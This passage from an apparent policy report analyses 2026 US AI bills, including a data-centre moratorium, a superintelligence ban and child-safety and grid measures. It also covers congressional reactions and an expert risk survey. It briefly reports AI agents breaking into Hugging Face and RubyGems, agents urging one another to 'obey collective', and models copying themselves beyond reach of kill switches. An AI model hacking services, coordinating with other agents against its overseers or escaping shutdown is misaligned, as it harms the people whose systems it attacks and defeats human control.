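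Sanders told reporters that Congress was "totally unprepared" for the changes already under way. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that the sponsors wanted time to write strong federal rules. The bill's findings cite both Dario Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will "wipe us out".

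A freeze would most help people who live near data centres or share a grid with them. It would start at once, without waiting for a regulator to hire staff, and would keep new demand for power from raising bills. But because it also covers upgrades, it could stop a company from replacing an old cooling system with one that uses less water.

Its effect on catastrophic risk is less certain. Less computing power for training should lower the chance that AI reaches the danger point in any one year. But companies could keep training models in the data centres they already have, and METR thought AI had probably caused most of Anthropic's recent speed-up. Companies could also build abroad, so Sanders would ban exports of chips and computers for AI to any country without comparable laws. At first that would probably mean every country, since it is hard to name one whose laws meet all his conditions.

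Workers would gain little directly. Employers could still replace staff with existing models, although scarcer and more expensive computing power might slow them down. Electricians and builders would lose work immediately. The bill does not mention children, and the freeze would do nothing for a teenager who already confides in a chatbot.

The bill makes more sense as leverage. Companies that badly want new data centres would have to accept safety reviews and protections for workers to get them. But Congress would have to meet every condition before construction could restart, so a deal on testing frontier models would not be enough. Congress would also need a policy that prevents AI from displacing workers, and nobody has yet devised one. A later Congress could repeal the freeze without meeting any of the conditions, so the leverage would last only while a majority supported the freeze.

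Sanders has not been able to test any of this because, as of June, the Commerce Committee had taken no action on his bill, according to Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). That month he proposed a public wealth fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The fund could help people who lose their jobs, but it might also give voters a financial interest in the growth of companies he wants to slow down.

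### From a private briefing to a ban

Sanders turned more towards catastrophic risk after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. He invited senators from both parties to a private one-hour briefing on 16 September. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* lists the speakers as Hinton, Future of Life Institute co-founder Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the break-in. Sanders scheduled nobody from the AI companies. In 2023, by contrast, the Senate invited technology executives to forums and asked which rules they could accept.

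Two weeks before the briefing, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their statement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes messages that OpenAI's agents sent one another, such as "We should obey collective". It also points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind. Casar complained that the most advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck", and Sanders thought it irresponsible to let companies continue when their own leaders said they were losing control.

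*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, initially defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. The bill they introduced on 23 September sets a higher threshold, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It would permanently ban AI that beats people in most domains or tasks, and AI that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

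The bill would also immediately pause work on any system trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more computing operations, the same threshold as in the EU's AI Act. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, which could take years. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before starting development and get final approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution.

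Some of the bill's support comes from inside the industry. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

### Would the ban catch today's models?

The bill would also ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the system's ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research, to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions.

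Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that this would outlaw models that companies already use. The sponsors' own press release described current models as able to hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Under the wording Reason reports, someone who downloaded a capable open model might be breaking the law just by keeping it.

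Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs. That may reassure people who make simple software, but it does not answer the objection about frontier models. The sponsors' summary offers a better reply. It says the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep an existing model after modifying it. This could work for some knowledge about weapons, but it is harder to see how a company could stop a model from speeding up AI research while keeping it good at programming.

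The objection is therefore right about the text. Some supporters may not mind, since Sanders wants to "hit the brakes" on frontier AI. But a legislature that wants to ban existing models should do so openly, with a compliance deadline, rather than through a list of warning signs of a future danger.

Gary Marcus wants an AI agency and is open to a pause of several years, but he opposes this bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he objects that a permanent ban in one country would leave America behind, and that measuring whether AI exceeds human ability is harder than the sponsors assume. He prefers Anthony Aguirre's proposal to let developers build more powerful general systems only after they convince a capable independent authority that they can control them. This would give companies a reason to solve the safety problem, whereas under a permanent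 ban they would also need to persuade Congress to change the law.

Sanders and Casar partly address the worry about other countries. Their bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, and Sanders has urged Trump to negotiate limits with China's president, Xi Jinping. But the American pause would begin before any such agreement. People who see a high chance of an American laboratory losing control of its AI might accept that, but those more worried about China building superintelligence first would not.

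Marcus also thinks the bill focuses on hypothetical dangers and neglects current ones. That criticism is unfair to Sanders's record but a reasonable description of the ban, which does nothing for workers who lose their jobs or households with high electricity bills.

In early December, soon after voters approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". Giella reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that he spoke about jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being before turning to human extinction. He admitted he was no expert and the experts' fears might prove wrong, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". He called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. He still talks about all the harms together, but his main proposals have shifted from data centres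 and workers towards preventing catastrophe.

### Hawley's four bills

Hawley introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 at a press conference with parents whose children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using chatbots. The act would ban AI companions for anyone under 18, while California's Adam's Law only limits how long children can use them. It would also require all chatbots to disclose that they are not human and have no professional qualifications. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encouraged them to harm themselves.

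By December 2025 Hawley had eleven co-sponsors, including four Republicans, according to his office's *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025) and his earlier announcement. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on 30 April 2026. Hawley said it overcame a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry", according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*. Civil liberties groups objected that its language was too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors*. Newsom had a similar worry when he vetoed California's AB 1064, but unlike Newsom, Hawley would accept a complete ban on companion apps for children.

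The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley wrote with Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, deals with catastrophic risk. It would set up a programme in the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. Developers would have to take part before they could release a model. The bill also lists misuse by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure and damage to labour markets among the dangers.

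Hawley called this bill "pretty modest" in an interview for Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, and said the country needed to track risks to national security. The bill is modest compared with Sanders's ban, but compulsory testing would go well beyond the voluntary access in Trump's June order. The Energy Department is a sensible choice, since it had already tested models for nuclear risks under Biden. It is less suited to assessing effects on the labour market, because its scientists could measure which office tasks a model can do, but not how quickly employers will use it to replace people.

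Hawley addresses that gap with a separate bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which he introduced with Mark Warner. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department how many people they had laid off because of AI. They would also report jobs they had decided not to fill, which would help count the young people they never hired. Like California's new reporting rules, the bill relies on employers to say honestly whether AI was the reason, and it gives no money to people who lose their jobs.

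Hawley and Blumenthal proposed the GRID Act, which would require new data centres to get their power from outside the public grid. Companies could keep building as long as they did not compete with households for electricity. This would protect households from higher electricity bills, the part of the environmental problem that voters see directly, more precisely than Sanders's freeze. But a data centre that burns gas in its own turbines still pollutes the air and adds to climate change.

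### Distrust, remedies and allies

Both senators distrust large technology companies, which helps explain why each took up such different harms. Sanders calls the people who run these companies "AI oligarchs", and many of his proposals would take decisions or money away from them. Hawley's bills would make companies disclose things they might prefer to keep private, such as layoffs and safety test results.

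Sanders relies heavily on forecasts by the executives he distrusts, which is a problem for his argument. The 73 scientists who wrote to Ursula von der Leyen dismissed such forecasts as marketing. Sanders could reply that a company's warning that its product might kill people is more believable than a boast about profits. That is partly true, but such a warning can also impress investors by suggesting that the product is powerful. The hacking incidents are better evidence for him because they don't depend on forecasts.

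Sanders also proposes federal approval before release, which could address both kinds of harm. One regulator could check whether a model helps people develop weapons, harms users' mental health or threatens their privacy, and could refuse approval on any of these grounds. This is the strongest argument for addressing several harms with one measure. But approval only works for harms that come from what a model does. It would not decide who pays for a power line or help an accountant whose employer replaces them with a safe model.

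Hawley's bills rely on different remedies, including a ban, a testing programme, a reporting duty and a rule about power supply, so each has to win support separately. Hawley has been much better than Sanders at finding co-sponsors. Sanders introduced the data-centre freeze with no Senate co-sponsors, although Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that he and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, both oppose data centres.

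| Bill | Lead sponsors | Harms it mainly addresses | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre moratorium | Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez | Catastrophe, jobs, electricity bills, environment | No committee action by June; not law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | Catastrophe | Introduced in September; not law |
| GUARD Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Harm to children | Passed committee 22–0 in April; not law |
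| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Catastrophe | Not law |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Hawley, Warner | Job loss | Not law |
| GRID Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Electricity bills | Not law |

Critics of broad packages often argue that they fail because every extra demand adds opponents. The comparison partly supports this, since the bill that got furthest deals with one harm and has sponsors from both parties. But children's safety is also an unusually popular cause, and Hawley's other narrow bills have not become law either. His progress on chatbots has not visibly helped his bill on testing frontier models.

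Hawley may still get legislation through before this Congress ends in January. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that in mid-November senators hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill. Congress has to pass that bill, and measures attached to it do not need their own floor time.

Supporters of a broad bill can reply that it is meant to change what politicians discuss, even if it doesn't pass. Marcus opposed the ban but welcomed having a text to debate. Casar has also begun to consider a narrower bill. In November, a day after METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing, he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. He then told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on this alone should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republicans. Jim Banks's letters suggest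 that some Republicans share the concern, though Banks himself would be unlikely to support a ban.

Casar has not accepted weaker limits in general. When Amodei proposed a law to slow AI development, Casar insisted that Congress "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A skinny bill would avoid some of the objections to the six precursor traits, but it would still have to define self-improvement, since programmers already use AI to build better AI. It would also leave job loss and electricity costs to other bills, which would compete with it for floor time.

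## Congress in 2026: the September warnings, the election and the bills

Sanders and Hawley could write bills, but they needed others to schedule votes. In the second week of September 2026, when a former Anthropic researcher's warning alarmed members of both parties, the House had four days in session left before the midterm elections. The Republican leaders of both chambers chose how to use that time. The votes they held are better evidence of priorities than members' statements, because politicians give up little by calling a risk urgent.

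### The April roundtable

Members had been raising very different worries about AI for months. On 16 April, a House Oversight subcommittee met executives and academics for a discussion called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", according to the Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, worried that federal workers were putting sensitive data into chatbots. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether it should be illegal to make AI pornography of real people. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised AI's energy use, its effect on the climate and its role in the war with Iran. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces kill.

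Anthropic had recently disclosed what Mythos could do, which frightened several members. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, replied that he didn't think AI would kill everyone, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's automated factories to Star Trek and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

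Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had no faith that Congress would pass sensible rules. He imagined that in ten years "the house is on fire", though people with short timelines would expect that sooner.

A roundtable does not produce a bill, so nobody had to rank these worries. Two members could agree that AI was urgent without wanting any of the same laws.

### What the Great American AI Act would trade

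In early June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do. In exchange, it would override state laws on AI model development for three years. States could still regulate deployment, meaning how companies and people use models.

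In Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Shakeel Hashim called the bill the most serious on AI safety so far, mainly because of its audits. It would give CAISI, the government's testing institute, $100 million a year and have it license independent auditors. Every frontier developer would have to hire one. These auditors would go further than those in Illinois by judging whether a developer was doing enough to prevent a catastrophe and recommending changes. The draft did not require companies to follow the recommendations, but an aide to Trahan told Hashim that the final bill would.

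Developers would get a single national rulebook and a three-year ban on states tightening the rules on building models. The public would get stronger audits than any state has required, and workers would get only more research into how AI affects the labour market.

State legislatures would lose the most. The override would probably cover SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois audits. It would probably also stop California from adopting much of what Newsom's experts later recommended, such as a cap on recursive self-improvement, because such a cap regulates how companies develop AI.

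The draft might also override some state protections for children, because development is hard to separate from deployment. A two-hour daily limit on a child's use of a companion chatbot clearly regulates deployment, but a rule that a company must train its chatbot not to encourage self-harm could count as regulating development. Hashim warned that the draft might override some child-safety laws without an adequate federal replacement. State laws on automated dismissals and on who pays for power lines seem less likely to be overridden, since they apply to employers and utilities rather than to people who build models.

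A three-year override is a much bigger concession for someone with a short timeline. If AI replaces a laboratory's researchers during 2027, states could not respond for most of the period that matters, and CAISI might still be licensing its first auditors. But waiting for a better bill is also most dangerous on a short timeline. The policy analyst Anton Leicht argued that passing this bill would at least start to build the federal institutions the country needs.

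Leicht's argument is persuasive if companies have to obey the auditors. Without that duty, Congress would mostly repeat what SB 53 already requires while stopping states from going further. Several safety groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, opposed the draft.

Obernolte and Trahan had introduced the bill by September, but it did not have enough support to pass. The election may have mattered more than the bill's contents. According to Hashim, House Democrats signalled that they would strongly oppose it because they did not want to give Republicans a win before the midterms. Republican leaders were also reportedly sceptical, and some senior Republicans thought the override too narrow.

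### Eight days in September

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon wrote on X that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his equity. Current employees backed him publicly. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that human extinction "could happen in the next few years".

Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that by Friday dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a select committee, a temporary panel devoted to one subject.

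The senior Democrat on one committee, who spoke anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a select committee because it would be "a waste" for staff to spend time learning about AI when a panel could do that for them.

Later that week, Anthropic said it had stopped several attempts by scientists to do research that could have led to biological weapons. Reporters also revealed that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, two months before they broke into Hugging Face.

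The companies' leaders responded over the weekend. Sam Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, given "everything happening with safety". Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down and that the largest companies should be allowed to coordinate the slowdown. According to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), Elon Musk also called for more government oversight.

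President Trump responded on social media, calling the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. His June export controls on Anthropic gave some support to the claim about government power.

Mike Johnson, the House speaker, made a fuller case against new rules on 15 September. He said AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and should slow down if they wanted to. But he opposed a moratorium because he thought America would then lose its lead over China.

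Self-regulation works badly for this problem. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, and companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law. That is why Amodei wanted permission to coordinate, so even Johnson's approach might need help from Congress. Johnson's point about China is better, but it is an argument against a pause, and most of the bills before Congress would not have imposed one.

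Senate Republicans held their weekly policy lunch the same day. Several said afterwards that they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth.

Congress can act quickly in a crisis. ABC News' article cites the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, when presidents and opposing parties worked together. In both cases, though, the damage had already begun, whereas Coxon was asking Congress to act beforehand. Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat, admitted that "we never do anything until we have a holy heck moment". Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, doubted that Congress would "get AI done", pointing out that it had not even passed a budget.

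### Kill switches and other bills

Members who wanted to act could choose from several bills. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had written one that would require developers to build a "kill switch" into frontier models. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

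That power is the main difference from Senator Kennedy's bill, which would leave the company in control of the switch. The power matters when a company is slow or unwilling to act, and OpenAI had been slow to notice its own agent's break-in at Hugging Face. Neither kind of switch would do much about a model that had copied itself to someone else's computers.

In the Senate, majority leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill they had not yet published. OpenAI supported the Commerce Committee talks on the bill. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were sceptical because they thought the result might let the industry police itself. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted independent testing and opposed overriding state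 laws if the federal standard was too weak.

Hawley was promoting his testing programme in the Energy Department, and Sanders was about to introduce his ban on superintelligence.

Most of these bills had sponsors from both parties, but they differed on whether private auditors, Homeland Security or the Energy Department should check AI companies. A member could want action and still oppose every bill. Thune, who had more control over the Senate's schedule than anyone else, said only that he would see whether his bill "gets any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, saw nothing ready for a vote.

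Many Democrats talked about AI as a job for 2027. Joe Morelle of New York said it "should be one of our top priorities in the next Congress". A minority party cannot schedule votes, so this does not show that they doubted the danger. But some of them had resisted the Great American AI Act in June, when a bipartisan bill was available. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, called regulating AI "so straightforward" compared with cutting the national debt, but the disagreements over who should do the checking suggest that it is harder than he thought.

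### The case that existing law is enough

Wimbish and Dayen (2026) thought Congress was panicking. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the left-leaning magazine The American Prospect, they argued that the government could use the laws it already had. They also suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic, which were spending investors' money very fast, wanted a slowdown for financial reasons. They described AI companies' plans to coordinate as "cartelization", including a standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were reportedly setting up. When Amodei said the public needed "to have a stake" in AI, they took it as a request for taxpayers' money.

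This suspicion is reasonable. An agreed slowdown would let each company spend less without falling behind the others, and Anthropic had investors to consider because it had filed confidentially in June to sell shares. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who was leaving the House, raised a similar worry, saying that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass those laws.

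But some of the people raising the alarm gave up money. Coxon surrendered his equity, and Altman put off a share sale. Technology shares also fell sharply two days after Democrats won control of Congress in November, partly because investors feared that the new majority would slow AI development. If regulation helped the industry, investors should have welcomed it. But they also feared that the companies' enormous spending would not pay off, which fits Wimbish and Dayen's account better.

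A company's motive for issuing a warning is weak evidence of whether the warning is true. The attacks on Hugging Face and RubyGems happened regardless of what Anthropic and OpenAI hoped to gain from a slowdown.

The argument about existing law is partly right. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI without needing a new statute. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, said in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) that restraints on AI might come from product liability law and tighter export controls.

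However, most of these laws apply only after somebody has suffered harm, which is too late for a catastrophe. They also give officials little power to inspect or hold back a model that a company has not released, as the White House found with Mythos in April. Existing law is therefore much better suited to dealing with harmful chatbots than with loss of control.

### Why the electricity bill went first

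Johnson did bring one data-centre bill to the floor that week, the Ratepayer Protection Act, by Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat. It was the electricity measure that News From The States judged the only plausible action before the election.

The bill would make state utility regulators consider rules requiring data centres to pay for the grid upgrades they need. Regulators would have to start within a year and finish within two, but could then reject the rules. Gold (2026) explains in *House Passes Bill Taking Aim at Data Center Electricity Costs* that Congress cannot force state regulators to follow federal standards on electricity rates under current law.

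The bill got this far because its sponsors had satisfied nearly everyone who might object. More than 300 utilities, technology companies and others had already signed Trump's voluntary pledge on electricity costs, parts of which the bill would write into law. Steelmakers had complained that the first version covered any very large user of electricity. A House committee narrowed it to data centres, and the American Iron and Steel Institute dropped its objection, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). The committee approved the bill unanimously on 21 July, as the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Congressman Gabe Evans’ Bipartisan Ratepayer Protection Act Passes Energy and Commerce Committee* (2026) announced.

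Members also needed something to show voters. Evans and Castor both faced close races, as did many of the bill's Republican co-sponsors. Republicans felt politically vulnerable because their 2025 tax law had included breaks that helped companies build data centres. Almost all House Republicans had also voted for an early version of that law that would have stopped states from regulating AI. In June 2026 Mike Lee, the Republican chair of the Senate's energy committee, still did not see data-centre legislation as a priority, according to E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*. By September his party's leaders were trying to get a bill to the president within days.

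Legislation on frontier models had none of these advantages. Trump opposed it, the companies disagreed about it, and voters would not have seen its benefits in their monthly bills.

The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3 on 16 September, then left until after the election. When reporters asked House Republicans what they planned to do about AI, some pointed to this bill, although it contains nothing on AI safety. Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the second-ranking House Republican, said it protected ratepayers "as you're building out A.I. infrastructure". This looks a little like crowding out, because members could answer questions about a harder issue by citing a bill that was easy to pass. But there is no sign that the same Republicans would otherwise have passed a safety bill.

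### How the Senate blocked it

Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican in a tight race, asked the Senate on 17 September to pass the House bill by unanimous consent. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on energy, objected that it was too weak. His own bill would have made data centres and other very large electricity users pay for the grid equipment they need, without leaving that decision to state regulators. Bernie Moreno, Ohio's other Republican senator, then objected to Heinrich's bill, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026).

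Thune tried again on 30 September, but the motion to take up the House bill failed 57 to 43, short of the 60 votes it needed. The four Democrats who voted in favour were Klobuchar, Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, and Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock of Georgia. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) quotes Thune as saying that Democrats only wanted to deny Republicans "another win in an election year". Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless" and wanted a law that made data centres cover their own costs.

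Schumer's description was fair. States can already write such rules, and even if the bill had passed in September, regulators could have taken until autumn 2028 to decide. Blocking it therefore did households little harm. Allison Clements, a former federal energy regulator, thought the bill was useful mainly for showing support for what states were already doing.

But the bill's weakness cannot be the whole reason Democrats blocked it. House Democrats had complained about that weakness since July, when Frank Pallone of New Jersey said such bills "don't go far enough", according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*, yet nearly all of them voted for the bill. Senate Democrats had to choose between blocking a popular bill and handing Husted a victory on the main issue in his race, according to Punchbowl News, quoted in Goddard's *Senate Democrats Block Data Center Bill*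 (2026). They blocked it, much as House Democrats had resisted the Great American AI Act in June. The approaching election gave members a reason to propose AI bills, but also a reason to stop their opponents from passing any.

### What members called urgent and what they voted on

The table compares what members asked for with what congressional leaders put to a vote before the election.

| Harm | What members said | Votes | Position when Congress left to campaign |
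|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Dozens called for urgent action after 8 September | No floor vote in either chamber | Several competing bills |
| Electricity costs | Both parties promised to protect households | House 417–3; Senate 57–43, with 60 needed | Stalled in the Senate |
| Harm to children | Both parties wanted new protections | Senate committee 22–0 on the GUARD Act; House 267–117 on the KIDS Act | Neither bill was law |

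Congress enacted none of these bills before the election. It had done even less about job loss. ABC News reported that Congress had not funded ways to help people adjust to the changes AI might bring.

Lack of time explains only part of this. The House passed the electricity bill under suspension of the rules, a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes but requires a two-thirds majority. It could have passed a safety bill in the same week if two-thirds of members had agreed on one, so lack of agreement was a bigger obstacle there than lack of floor time. The Senate is slower because a single objection can force its leaders to spend days on a bill. Thune said on 17 September that when the Senate would return to the electricity bill depended on how quickly it finished other business.

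The short session ruled out a compromise. Sponsors of the different safety bills might have merged them over several months, as OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their ballot measures in California, but they could not do so in four days.

### The November election

Voters in some places could act on data centres without waiting for Congress. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that they favoured limits in 40 of 41 local contests on 3 November. A later count put the total at 46 of 47. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to review certain developments, including data centres.

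Bonatesta's count includes five complete bans and 12 partial ones. Some of the other measures were only advisory, and in some places voters rejected a proposal that favoured data centres, so these totals do not mean that 46 towns banned data centres. More than half of the 41 contests were in Ohio. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists Ohio communities that banned only sites using more than 25 megawatts.

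A local ban protects people nearby from noise and strain on their water supply, but a company can build somewhere else. The votes therefore probably did little to reduce the country's total computing power or the catastrophic risk that comes with it. Towns also can't hold a comparable vote on how OpenAI tests its models.

Ohio's Senate race was also partly about data centres. Sherrod Brown, the Democratic challenger, called Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him. Husted had led the Senate push for the electricity bill, but one result cannot show whether he would have won if it had passed.

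Other Democrats campaigned on AI more broadly. Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat in Michigan after calling for an independent agency with the power to police AI companies. In Georgia, Ossoff presented AI as another example of "the crushing weakness of our politics". He urged sweeping action in Washington, and two weeks later he was one of the four Democrats who voted to advance the modest electricity bill. The two positions are compatible, and the broader action he wanted had not reached a vote.

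### Plans for January

Democrats won both chambers, so they will set Congress's schedule from January 2027. Within days of the election, they promised many AI bills, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Schumer, who expects to become majority leader, listed protection from data centres' energy costs among his priorities. Trahan planned to require independent experts to test leading models against safety standards, and to make clear that companies can be liable for harm their AI causes.

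Landsman was preparing a single "mega" bill on data centres' electricity costs, water use and secrecy. The trade publication Broadband Breakfast, which carried Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026), reported his plan on 3 December.

Some members wanted to change how Congress works on AI before deciding which laws to pass. Moran joined two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, to launch an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. Whitesides said Washington too often treated doing nothing and banning AI as the only choices. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, proposed a committee of both chambers modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946.

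Slotkin's idea would change more than a caucus, an informal group that can build support for a bill but cannot send one to the floor. The atomic energy committee had the power to send bills to the floor, which is very unusual for a joint committee. One powerful committee would also reduce the fights over jurisdiction that have made some House Democrats wary of a select committee. But creating it would take time and political capital at the start of the session, when people with the shortest timelines most want Congress to pass a law.

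Democratic committee chairs will immediately be able to compel witnesses to testify, and Greg Casar wants AI executives to do so under oath. In October Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, and other senior House Democrats asked five companies to report cases in which their AI did things its designers did not intend. A chair can follow up such a request with a subpoena, which does not need the president's signature and could give Congress evidence about unreleased models within weeks.

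New laws will be much harder, because Trump can veto them and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. The House vote on the electricity bill shows that AI measures can reach two-thirds when they demand very little. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thought legislation was more likely than people expected, because a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. Such a law would help with later dangers but not with the crisis that prompted it. Mills also suggested that Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass every year, as senators were already trying to do by adding online safety measures to the defence bill.

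## Which risks experts, US federal documents and the public put first

Before the 2026 election, Congress voted on electricity costs and children's online safety but never on frontier models. Party tactics and a short session explain much of that, so the votes are a poor guide to which risks people consider most serious. Researchers have tried to measure these priorities more directly by surveying experts, counting which risks federal documents cover, and testing messages on the public.

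### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to judge 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

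The experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

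| Risk | Experts in that field | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21% | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | 17% | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | Above 10% | 11% |

The 17% for environmental harm comes from PPC Land, a marketing news site that covered the study. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can do things such as deceive people, hack, help develop weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, loss of control or an accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to attack others. The two categories overlap, since a model that helped somebody make a bioweapon would fit both.

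The experts think that, if nothing changes, the risks closest to this report's definition of catastrophic risk are the most likely to end in catastrophe. They expect mitigations to remove most of the difference between these risks and the others. With mitigations, the chance of catastrophe falls by about ten percentage points for dangerous capabilities and by only five for environmental harm.

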